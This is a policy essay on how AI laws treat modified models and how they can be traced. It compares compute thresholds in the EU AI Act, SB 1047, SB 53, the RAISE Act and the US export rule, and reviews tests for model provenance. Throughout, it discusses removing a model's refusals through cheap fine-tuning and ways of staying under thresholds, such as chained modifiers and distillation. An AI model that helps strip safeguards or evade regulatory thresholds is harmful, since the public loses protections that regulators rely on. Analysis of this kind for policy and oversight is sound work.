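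This criterion is separate from the rule on "substantial modification" of high-risk systems. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* draws the same distinction. A company could cross one threshold without the other, for example by turning a lightly fine-tuned model into a tool for screening job applicants.

### When the original compute is unknown

A modifier can't calculate one-third of a number that the original developer has kept secret. If the modifier can't reasonably know or estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

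- one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²⁴, if the original model has systemic risk;
- one-third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²², if it doesn't.

At Model A's rate, these cost about $4.6 million and $46,000. The substitute threshold for Model A is therefore one-twentieth of the normal one, and Change 2, the $5.6 million specialization, counts as a new model only because the modifier doesn't know how much compute the developer used.

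The difference can be even larger for smaller models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10²⁴ FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold. A modifier who knows that figure can use up to 3×10²⁴ FLOP without becoming a provider, while one who doesn't know it can use only about a ninetieth as much.

Missing compute figures may be fairly common for open-weight models in this range. Developers who release them under a free and open-source license don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other providers must prepare for regulators and business customers, unless the model has systemic risk. A modifier can still estimate the training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, if the developer has published both.

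### Changes by the original developer

The one-third criterion doesn't apply to the original provider. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run and counts everything the provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that this includes fine-tuning for specialization, before or after release.

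By this definition, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 appears to be the same model as GLM-5.2, because Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning. It has a new name and is much better at hacking, but neither makes it a new model. The same goes for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3.

Even when the law treats two versions as one model, the provider has to keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's life. Z.ai therefore couldn't rely on an old assessment for a newer version. The Commission also has a good reason to define a model broadly, because developers constantly distill, quantize and merge their own models, and it would be hard to determine where one model ended and the next began.

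But the same change can have different legal effects depending on who makes it. If the original developer of the earlier model, trained with 9×10²⁴ FLOP, adds another 2×10²⁴, the total reaches 1.1×10²⁵, so the Act presumes systemic risk and the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks. If an outsider adds the same amount, it is only 22% of the original compute, so they aren't a provider under the criterion. Apparently nobody then has to notify the Commission, although the two resulting models could be identical.

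It isn't always obvious who made a change. The Commission thinks control over the weights may be an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service. With open weights, the modifier controls a separate copy and so is more clearly a separate party from the developer.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have regulated "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. An earlier version treated a fine-tuned model as new if the fine-tuning took at least 25% of the original compute. The final version replaced this percentage with a fixed threshold of 3×10²⁵ operations and a cost above $10 million, as the National Law Review explains.

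The developer would have assessed the cost using the average market price of cloud computing when fine-tuning began, according to the law firm Pillsbury. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen with inflation, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

At $2 per chip-hour, 3×10²⁵ FLOP costs about $42 million, so the $10 million condition would have made no difference at first. Once the price fell below 48 cents per chip-hour, the condition would have exempted ordinary companies that reached the compute threshold for less than $10 million.

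The California Legislature's *SB 1047* also used a second category, the "covered model derivative", for versions that still belonged with the original. The bill restricted making either a covered model or a derivative available to the public, so the original developer had to consider derivatives too. In the July 2024 version, derivatives included copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10²⁵ operations, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). A copy fine-tuned with more than that was a new model. The *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger thezvi explains the threshold in the same way.

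The final version created a problem by also applying the $10 million condition to fine-tuned derivatives. Inside Global Tech reads it as covering only copies whose fine-tuning used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. On that reading, Changes 1 and 2 would produce neither new models nor derivatives. This would still be true if the compute figure were an upper limit, as in the July version, because the changes cost $140 and $5.6 million, both below $10 million.

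The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Quantization needs no new data, so a quantized copy would fall under a separate clause on other modifications. Pillsbury's summary of that clause mentions no minimum cost. A quantized copy that behaved almost exactly like Model A would then be a derivative, while a copy fine-tuned for $140 to remove its refusals would not.

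The legislature probably did not want this, and a court might well have rejected it. Pillsbury lists fine-tuned copies as derivatives without any cost condition. The problem arises because a minimum cost has opposite effects in the two definitions. It spares people who make small changes when it is part of the definition of a new model, but in the definition of a derivative it means the original developer need not consider the cheapest changes, including the removal of refusals.

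### The US export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt, but a company could download one, train it further and keep the new weights secret. The agency therefore had to decide when further training produced a closed model subject to the rule.

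The improved model stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5×10²⁵ operations or 25%, whichever was higher. (The agency's introduction to the rule gives 2×10²⁵, but the regulation itself has the higher figure.) The regulation is unclear about what the 25% is a share of. If it is a share of the original model's training compute, the threshold for Model A is 5×10²⁵ operations, and all three changes are exempt. As the law firm Perkins Coie explains, the threshold mattered only for closed models derived from open ones. Anyone who published the improved weights was exempt, however much compute they had used.

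The fixed threshold and the percentage threshold are equal when the original model was trained with 10²⁶ operations. The fixed threshold is higher for smaller originals, and the percentage threshold is higher for larger ones. Using whichever is higher therefore helps people who modify either kind, which makes it the more permissive way to combine the two thresholds.

By contrast, closed models that were already controlled stayed under the rule even after their weights were fine-tuned or quantized abroad, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Specially approved data-center operators could fine-tune a controlled model using at most 25% of its original training compute.

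The rule also had a 10% threshold for data generated by other models. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trained a small model with 10²⁴ operations, entirely on unpublished answers from a closed model that took 2×10²⁶. The small model would count as having used more than 2×10²⁶ operations, although its own training used only 1% of the rule's compute threshold. The count therefore reflected some of what a model gains through distillation.

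The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, which left the rule's legal status unclear. A year later, the Government Accountability Office concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury considered the original rule still legally in effect. In November 2026, the department formally removed the control on weights, which settled the matter for them.

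### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, sets no percentage threshold for when a modified model counts as new. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Model A already exceeded that, so its modified versions do too. But the law's duties apply to a frontier developer, meaning someone who has used or intends to use that much compute to train the model. An outsider who spends $140, or even $56 million, modifying Model A would apparently not qualify.

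The original developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase. A version of Model A that no longer refuses requests could reasonably qualify, regardless of how much compute the modification used, but only when a frontier developer deploys it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. The bill that the legislature passed that June also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Hochul signed it after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

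### Model A under each threshold

The table applies each rule to the three changes, each made separately to Model A. Unless stated otherwise, an outsider makes the change. For the export rule, "new" means the change would have ended the exemption for models derived from published ones.

| Rule | Threshold for Model A | Change 1: remove refusals (10²⁰ FLOP) | Change 2: specialize (4×10²⁴ FLOP) | Change 3: continue general training (4×10²⁵ FLOP) |
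|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | 6.7×10²⁵ FLOP | not new | not new | not new |
| EU, original compute unknown | 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP | not new | new | new |
| EU, changes by Model A's developer | none | not new | not new | not new |
| SB 1047, earlier version | 5×10²⁵ FLOP | not new | not new | not new |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 3×10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million | not new | not new | new |
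| US export rule (removed) | 5×10²⁵ FLOP | not new | not new | not new |
| SB 53 | over 10²⁶ FLOP by the modifier | not new | not new | not new |

Change 3 creates a new model under SB 1047's final version and under the EU's fixed substitute, but not under the percentage thresholds. If Model A's developer had used 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP instead of 2×10²⁶, Change 3 would have used 36% as much compute as the original, enough to create a new model under every percentage threshold in the table.

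Relative thresholds allow much more compute for modifications as models grow. For an original trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, a one-third threshold is more compute than Model A's entire training used, while SB 1047's fixed threshold is only 3% of the original's compute. Removing the refusals (Change 1) does not create a new model under any of these rules, and still would not if it took ten thousand times as much compute.

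### The case for counting compute

A company planning to fine-tune a model knows roughly how many chips it will rent and for how long, so it can calculate its compute and find out whether it will become a provider before spending any money. A behavioral test gives the answer only after the work is done. Compute also takes much less effort to check than a set of capability profiles, which matters when most of the people affected are small companies or hobbyists.

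There is a good argument for using a percentage as well. By the rule of thumb used for Beam, training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token. The Bureau of Industry and Security derives this from 2N operations for running the model forward and 4N for working out how to adjust its weights. If the developer trained on D tokens and the modifier trains the same model on a further D′, then

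C_mod / C_orig = 6ND′ / 6ND = D′ / D.

For ordinary training of all the weights, model size cancels out of the EU criterion, so a modifier meets it by using more than one-third as much data as the original developer. The Commission uses this to argue that a percentage treats large and small models equally. With a fixed threshold, the modifier of a large model would reach it with far less data than the modifier of a small one.

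This is convincing as a way to decide who has changed a model enough to need separate documentation. A modifier who has used that much new data has information about sources and copyright that the original developer can't supply. It is less convincing for safety, because the harm a modified model could do doesn't depend on how large its training data was relative to the original's.

Compute is also somewhat related to a model's ability. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls it a "reasonable proxy" for performance and cites research showing that models generally improve with more compute. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one for now, and plans to look for other criteria that small companies could apply easily. Both have kept the option to change the method.

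The high EU threshold also spares almost everybody who adapts a model to a new language or a company's documents from checking whether they have become an AI provider under EU law, because very few of the modified models among the millions on Hugging Face would meet it.

### What compute thresholds miss

The Commission bases the one-third figure on an "expectation" that so much extra training will significantly change a model. That is plausible, though a large training run can fail. But using the figure to exclude smaller modifications also assumes that they usually don't change a model significantly. Davidson and colleagues estimated large gains from cheap fine-tuning, which contradicts this assumption, and removing refusals is even cheaper.

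Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. The EU would have to reduce its threshold for Model A by a factor of about 670,000 to catch Change 1. That would also catch many harmless changes that use as much compute or more, so no compute threshold can separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

A percentage threshold also allows more spending on the models where a small improvement could be most dangerous. An outsider could spend tens of millions of dollars improving Model A at hacking, and the result would still not legally be a new model.

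Defenders of the criterion can reply that it was never meant to stop criminals. Somebody who removes a model's refusals in order to build a weapon won't notify the Commission, wherever it sets the threshold. This is true, but many people who publish modified models aren't criminals, and some would test them or add a warning if they had to.

A better defense is that the law still covers changes below the threshold. The Commission justifies duties for large modifications partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should try to foresee smaller ones, and removing refusals is about as foreseeable as a modification can be. The EU criterion would then leave Model A's developer responsible for Change 1, though who should be responsible is a separate issue.

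### Defining a model by its purpose

Lawmakers have taken a different approach to AI that makes sexual images of children. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create such images. Because the definition depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool to do, a small add-on trained in an afternoon can qualify as easily as a model trained from scratch.

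The EU added a similar ban to the AI Act in 2026. The ban also covers intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, it prohibits placing an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating this material, placing one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent its creation, and using a system to create it. Providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

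The part of the ban about safety measures applies regardless of purpose. Someone who removes an image generator's safeguards and offers it to the public in the EU could break the rule without wanting anybody to make illegal images, even if the removal took almost no compute. A regulator doesn't have to decide whether the altered generator is a new model, because the ban applies to old and new models alike.

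However, the ban covers AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A model is usually one component of a system. Someone who publishes only a file of weights might argue that it isn't a system yet. That argument would be weaker for someone who runs a website where visitors type a request and receive a picture.

A test based on purpose works well here because there is hardly any legitimate reason to build such a generator. It would work much less well for hacking or biology, where defenders and researchers want many of the same abilities as attackers. A prosecutor might be able to prove a generator's purpose from its training images or advertising, but a general-purpose model without refusals has no single purpose to prove.

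Defining regulated models by their purpose could still cover a few narrow cases that compute thresholds miss, such as a model fine-tuned on instructions for making nerve agents and advertised for that use. It would not cover an ordinary release of Model A without its refusals, which might be more useful to an attacker than the nerve-agent model.

### Combining compute and risk

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test for separating substantial from insubstantial modifications under the AI Act. It combines a threshold for the compute a modification used with "consequence scanning", a structured way of assessing risk by asking what a change might lead to, intended or not. They also classify the technical ways of modifying a general-purpose model and the compliance burden that comes with each.

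The effect of such a test depends heavily on how a regulator combines the two parts. Let t be the compute threshold as a share of the original training, and let ε again be the increase in risk that the regulator is willing to ignore. One version would treat a modified model θ as new if

C_mod / C_orig > t **or** r(θ) − r(θ₀) > ε.

The stricter-sounding alternative replaces "or" with "and", so that a model is new only if it meets both conditions.

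Suppose t is one-third, and the assessment shows that Changes 1 and 3 raise the risk by more than ε while Change 2, the specialization in land registers, does not. Changes 1 and 3 would then produce new models under the "or" version, but none of the three changes would under the "and" version, since none uses one-third of Model A's compute. The "and" version would therefore cover even fewer models than the current EU criterion. Assessing risk only for changes above the compute threshold has the same result as the "and" version.

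Only the "or" version, in which either compute or increased risk can make a new model, covers dangerous changes that take little compute. But it loses some advantages of a test based on compute alone. Everyone who modifies a model would have to consider the risk, including a hobbyist who quantizes one to fit a laptop. Two honest assessors might also disagree about whether the risk had increased enough, whereas they would probably get similar figures for the compute.

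A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring a much shorter risk assessment for common changes. Someone who only quantized a model might rely on published tests, while someone who fine-tuned it might repeat a short refusal check. Only a large drop in refusals, or training in a sensitive field such as virology, would require a full assessment. Change 1 would fail the refusal check immediately, and the archive that specialized Model A in land registers would probably pass.

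The modifier would still have to do the training before learning whether the result counts as a new model. That is a serious drawback for a company deciding whether to invest $56 million, but a small one for somebody spending $140. It also harms safety less than one might expect, because a modifier who learns that the result does count can still decide not to publish the weights.

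## How can thresholds be avoided, and can a modified model be traced?

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by improving a model in ways the threshold doesn't count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four such ways: fine-tuning a model that starts out below the threshold, training a new model with the help of an existing one, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute each time the model answers a request. They wrote about the AI Act and a US executive order that required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York now use the same figure.

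All four are ordinary engineering practices, and most people who use them aren't trying to avoid a law. A rule change aimed at evaders will therefore affect other people too.

### Fine-tuning from below the threshold

A developer could train a model with 9×10²⁵ FLOP and later fine-tune it with another 3×10²⁵. A single training run of 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP would have triggered the order's reporting duty, but the order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold.

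The simplest fix is to count all training cumulatively, as the AI Act does. Pistillo and Villalobos thought this would go too far in the United States, because it would include safety training and other small adjustments that regulators couldn't realistically track. They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one run or in total.

They derive the 15% from research on test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If compute rises by a fraction x, the loss falls by 2% when

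(1 + x)^(−0.15) = 0.98, which gives x ≈ 0.144.

They chose 2% because the loss has a standard deviation of about 1%, so a smaller improvement could be chance.

The 15% therefore marks the smallest general improvement that someone could reliably detect. That tells a regulator little about danger, since removing refusals takes far less compute. But the proposal wouldn't burden many people. For a model near 10²⁶ FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 15% at over $15 million. (They also suggest that the rule would bring in models first trained with 1.5×10²⁵ operations, which looks like a slip. Such a model would need fine-tuning worth almost six times its original training to reach 10²⁶.)

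California's SB 53 counts all later training toward its threshold, however small the amount. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York adopted nearly the same wording in March 2026, and that it takes effect in January 2027. California's rule mostly affects large developers who fine-tune their own models, because the law rarely applies to outsiders who modify them.

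### Three companies under one limit

A hypothetical developer trains Model B with 6×10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the weights. Under the EU's one-third criterion, a modifier who counts only their own compute can add up to 2×10²⁴ FLOP without becoming a provider. Three companies then improve the model in turn, each starting from the previous company's published version.

| | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of Model B's training | All additions so far | Total with Model B |
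|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 1.8×10²⁴ | 30% | 1.8×10²⁴ | 7.8×10²⁴ |
| Company 2 | 1.8×10²⁴ | 30% | 3.6×10²⁴ | 9.6×10²⁴ |
| Company 3 | 1.8×10²⁴ | 30% | 5.4×10²⁴ | 1.14×10²⁵ |

Each company spends about $2.5 million at the rate used for Model A, and none becomes a provider. Together they have added 90% of the original compute, bringing the total above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. If each company could instead add a third of all the compute used before its own modification, three of them could multiply the original compute by (4/3)³, or about 2.4.

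With cumulative counting, Company 2 crosses the one-third limit and Company 3 also crosses 10²⁵. But so does a hobbyist who then spends $14 adapting Company 3's model to a local dialect. Treating the hobbyist as a provider would be absurd, so cumulative counting needs a minimum for each person's own contribution. If the minimum were 1% of the original compute, evaders would need 34 separate contributors to add a third of it without any of them reaching the minimum. The rule should also count a company and its subsidiaries as one contributor. New York already groups affiliates when it measures a developer's revenue.

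Company 3 also has to find out how much compute the other two used, and may have to estimate it. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. Company 3 could honestly report 8.8×10²⁴ FLOP and remain below the systemic-risk threshold.

### Distillation and merging

A distilled model, or student, need not contain any of its teacher's weights, so a definition that covers only altered copies will not include it. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a student learns from a teacher's demonstrations and may surpass the teacher. Reincarnation reuses earlier trained agents to speed up the training of a new one.

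They estimate that these methods reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten. The evidence for distillation is thin, because some of it compares the sizes of teachers and students, and a smaller student isn't necessarily as capable as its teacher. In the one set of training runs they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

One of their repairs would cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold. This clearly overreaches, because a student could be small and weak. A team of six made Orca, a student of ChatGPT and GPT-4 with only 13 billion parameters. Their other repair would divide the threshold by ten for any model made this way, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. That assumes that learning from a teacher always saves the maximum amount of training compute. If it saved only 2.5 times, a student trained on 10²⁵ FLOP would face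 the rules even though its abilities matched those of a model trained from scratch on 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the normal threshold.

New York's original law was narrower because it covered distillation only when the compute cost at least $5 million. At Model A's rate, that buys about 3.6×10²⁴ FLOP, so the law would not have covered small teams. It also defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The March amendment deleted the distillation provision, according to Cooley. A model distilled from a frontier model now counts as a frontier model in New York only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

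The European Commission also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. It counts the compute used to generate the student's training data, including answers the developer threw away, but only if the data isn't public. This adds very little, since generating 10 billion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2×10²¹ FLOP, far less than training such a teacher would. Compute is therefore a poor way to regulate distillation, because counting the teacher's training exaggerates what the student gained, while leaving it out ignores most of that gain.

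When models are merged, the Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that went into the result. Merging two unrelated models trained with 6×10²⁴ FLOP each therefore gives a model with 1.2×10²⁵. But people often merge versions of the same original. Two lightly fine-tuned copies of Model B share almost all their training, and the guidelines don't specify whether to count that shared training once or twice. Counting it once makes sense, because averaging two near-copies doesn't double what they learned, but a regulator would have to know that the two models have a common ancestor.

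### Enlarging a model or running it for longer

A developer can build a large model around a smaller trained one and then train the whole. Pistillo and Villalobos cite figures of 20% to 76% less compute than training the large model from scratch. They suggest lowering the 10²⁶ threshold to 5×10²⁵ for enlarged models, or to 2×10²⁵ to be cautious. The lower threshold would be harsh on a developer who saved only 20%. The European Commission takes a better approach by adding the compute used to train the inherited weights to the total. This doesn't account for the saving, but it prevents a developer from leaving the first stage of training out of the count.

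The last route they describe is to use more compute on each answer, for example by generating many attempts and keeping the best. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace about 100 times as much training. By that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run at 1,000 times its usual compute would perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

This fix is too broad, especially for open weights. The same file would be below the threshold on one person's laptop and above it in someone else's data center, and its developer would control neither. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves doubt that many developers would choose such an expensive way around the law. They also warn that enforcement would be hard in math and coding, where the savings are larger and regulators might have to monitor hundreds of models. Running costs already belong in the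 modification budget, which is a better place for them than the definition of a model.

### What public registries show

Cumulative counting works only if somebody can establish which model each modified version came from. The obvious place to start is a public registry such as Hugging Face, which listed over 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama alone in December 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Uploaders often name the model they started from, and Meta's license requires developers to acknowledge when a product is built on Llama 3.

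Such labels are useful for studying honest users, but they can be wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model popular with researchers, had almost certainly been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one documented. Someone avoiding a threshold could leave the label out, so a regulator would need evidence from the model itself.

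### Comparing two models' weights

The strongest tests compare weights directly. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, so each internal unit starts out different. Fine-tuning changes the units but normally leaves them in the same positions. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another, then checks whether the matched units are in the same order. If the models were trained independently, any agreement in the order is due to chance.

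The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing agreement at least this strong if the models were unrelated. Zhu and colleagues tested the 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design and identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer to store in the usual format. One model, Llemma, had received further training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. That exceeds the EU's one-third threshold, so a model can be changed enough to count as new in law and still be easy to trace. The test also did not falsely link two models trained on the same data from different random starting points.

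Anyone can defeat this version by shuffling the internal units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that lines up the units in two ways and checks whether the two alignments agree, since shuffling affects both alike. It has no exact guarantee against false alarms, but it separated the related pairs from 141 unrelated ones. It still worked after they retrained any one of a model's 32 main layers from scratch. The test could also show which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when cutting the model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. Finding shared parts like this should also help trace some merged models.

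The tests have two limitations that matter for a legal rule. They classify a distilled student model as independent if it was trained from its own random starting weights. They also can't distinguish a parent model from a sibling, so a regulator could show that Company 3's model is related to Model B, but not that it came through Company 2.

### Testing a model through its answers

If a company offers a suspect model only as an online service, an investigator can't see its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect and its possible parent random prompts and count how often the two models choose the same next word or piece of a word. They then check whether the suspect agrees with that parent more than with several unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the models they flagged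 were derivatives, and they found 80–90% of all derivatives. They warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide a relationship and that similar training data can suggest one that doesn't exist.

The test can perform much worse in other conditions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) ran it on pairs in which the suspect often received prompts in a different format from those given to the parent. When set to falsely flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the test found only 19% of the related ones.

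Their own method, Stemma, tests a suspect model with multiple-choice questions to which the original model firmly gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give. Choosing the 40 questions requires the original's internal scores, but testing the suspect requires only its text answers. Among 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs at the same 1% false-alarm rate. These included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions, but the overall rate doesn't show how well the method worked on each kind. Someone who knows where the questions come from could train a model to answer them differently.

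Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for screening a registry. Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 models, of which 1,000 come from Model A. Stemma would correctly flag about 878 and wrongly flag about 990, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use Stemma as the sole basis for enforcement.

Kuditipudi and colleagues offer stronger evidence, but their test requires knowing the order in which the original developer used its training data. Models tend to predict text from late in their training better than text from earlier. If a suspect model predicts the original's later training examples better than its earlier ones, it was probably derived from the original. An unrelated model should not show this pattern, because the developer shuffled the data at random.

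In tests on more than 40 derivatives, Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. At a cutoff of 10⁻⁸, screening a million unrelated models would produce an average of 0.01 false matches. The derivatives tested included models merged by averaging several fine-tuned versions, but the researchers didn't report results for distillation. Three of the models that were hardest to trace had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

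The investigator can estimate the necessary probabilities from a service's text answers, but may need millions of tokens. The evidence is weaker if the investigator has only text the service has already produced. One method for this case needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another can work with a few hundred, but in small trials it failed after someone fine-tuned the model on as little as 1% of the original amount of data. Most developers of open-weight models also keep their training data secret, but they could run the test themselves or disclose the order of one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, for someone else to check.

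### Marks planted before release

A developer can also plant a fingerprint in the weights, for instance by training the model to complete a secret random string. An investigator can give a suspect model the start of the string and see whether it produces the rest. An unrelated model would almost never guess a long string, so a match is convincing evidence that the suspect was derived from the original. A missing fingerprint proves little, because someone may have trained it away. The method can't trace models already released without a fingerprint, and a model distilled from the original would probably inherit the secret only if it appeared in the original's answers.

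Watermarks in generated text are less useful here because the software that picks each word usually adds them, and anyone running open weights can use different software. Developers can train a model to produce the watermark by itself, but Zhu and colleagues cite research in which it didn't survive further fine-tuning. *READER* (2026) distinguishes marks and weight comparisons from audits that begin after deployment, when the investigator may have only a record of the model's answers.

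| Evidence | What the investigator needs | Reported accuracy | After modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison (Zhu and colleagues) | both models' weights | all 69 related pairs found | survives heavy fine-tuning; finds shared layers; treats distilled models as independent |
| Order of training data (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | the original's data order and many queries to the suspect | p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of 40-odd derivatives | survives most fine-tuning and averaging |
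| Agreement on next words (Nikolić and colleagues) | answers from both models and from unrelated ones | 80–90% of derivatives found; 90–95% of flags correct | weaker after heavy fine-tuning |
| Multiple-choice answers (Zhang and colleagues) | the original's internal scores and the suspect's answers | 87.8% found at 1% false alarms | merged and distilled versions included in the overall rate |
| Planted fingerprint | the secret and the suspect's answers | depends on the length of the secret | a modifier may remove it |

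Researchers ran nearly all of these tests on models whose makers weren't trying to hide their origin. The error rates would probably be worse if the makers were trying to hide it.

### Which rules could a regulator enforce?

If a regulator has the file, it can enforce a rule about the released checkpoint without any of these tests, because the file's digital fingerprint shows whether it is that checkpoint. The rule is harder to enforce when the model runs behind an online service. Output tests can suggest that the service uses some version of Model A, but they are designed to detect modified versions too, so they can't show that it uses the exact file.

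A rule about nearby models needs proof of ancestry and a measurement of distance, and the tests provide only the proof of ancestry. A tiny p-value means that two models are almost certainly related, but it doesn't measure how close they are. Zhu and colleagues got the same extreme p-value for Llemma as for a lightly fine-tuned chat model. Comparing outputs wouldn't provide that measurement either, since they found that Code Llama's outputs were further from those of its parent, Llama 2, than an independently trained model's were.

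A regulator could still enforce a limit based on behavior by proving where the model came from and then testing its abilities and refusals. A limit based on compute would be much harder to enforce because the weights don't reliably show how much compute each modifier used. The regulator would have to depend on the modifiers' records or estimates, so cumulative counting would work mainly on companies that cooperate.

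A rule about the reachable set applies to the original developer before release, so the regulator can enforce it without tracing anyone. Tracing could help later by giving a reason to recheck the developer's search if a dangerous model appeared with weights that matched Model A's. But the match wouldn't show whether the modifier had stayed within the assumed budget. If the dangerous model had been trained by distillation from Model A, comparing weights might show no connection.

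## Who should answer for a modified model?

Even if a dangerous model is proven to have come from Model A, who should have prevented the harm depends largely on what the rule covers. If the rule covers only the released checkpoint, Model A's developer answers for the published file, and nobody answers under that rule for a version with its refusals removed. If a modified version counts as a new model, whoever modified it takes on the duties. Under a reachable-set rule, Model A's developer has to answer before release for what strangers might do with the model afterwards.

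Nobody is well placed to take full responsibility for a modified model. The developer can't control other people's copies. The modifier knows what changed and could decide not to publish the result, but may be a hobbyist with little idea of the risk, or someone who wants to cause harm.

### Three ways to assign the duty

Williams and colleagues compare three options, which a government could combine.

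The first option is to regulate modifiers directly. They might have to register, update the original documentation, test the modified model, replace any safeguards they had weakened, and report incidents. The regulator could then act directly against a risky modification, and well-meaning modifiers would know what to do. But the rule would cover thousands of very different people. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rule because they couldn't afford to comply or didn't expect anyone to enforce it.

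The second option is to make the original developer reduce the risks of modification, which keeps the number of regulated companies small. Hacker and Holweg argue that starting with the developer makes economic sense because one company can often act at the source more cheaply than a thousand can later. This is a good argument for having the developer find faults in the original model, but it is weaker for deliberate removal of refusals, which the modifier could avoid at no cost.

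Many of the duties that Williams and colleagues list for developers, such as vetting customers and watching their fine-tuning, work only while the developer keeps the weights private. Three still make sense for a model with public weights: testing likely modifications before release, leaving a safety margin for them, and telling modifiers about the model's limits. The first two come close to a reachable-set rule.

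The third option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify tort law, the law on compensation for harm, without new regulation. Tort law can deal with harms nobody predicted, and it costs little when nothing goes wrong. But victims may struggle to prove that a developer was careless and that this caused the harm, and courts adapt slowly. Tort law also deters people only up to what they can pay, and somebody who spent $140 removing Model A's refusals could not compensate the victims of an epidemic.

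Williams and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, issuing guidance. They also recommend requiring developers to consider modification wherever a law already requires them to manage risk. They would regulate modifiers only if modified models still caused enough harm. This order spares ordinary companies a lot of paperwork, but there may never be enough evidence to justify regulating modifiers because, as they acknowledge, it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm.

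### Choosing which modifiers to regulate

A good criterion for choosing which modifiers to regulate would track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many people. Every criterion that Williams and colleagues examine falls short on at least one of these points.

| What the criterion looks at | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the modifier | revenue or number of employees | says little about risk |
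| Control | whether the modifier holds the weights | may seem to penalize open models |
| Amount of compute, money or data | more than a fixed amount, or a share of the original | misses cheap changes; modifiers can stop just below it |
| Kind of modification | any change to safety features | doesn't show how large the change was; new techniques may avoid it |
| Kind of data | material on chemical or biological weapons | hard to separate from ordinary biology |
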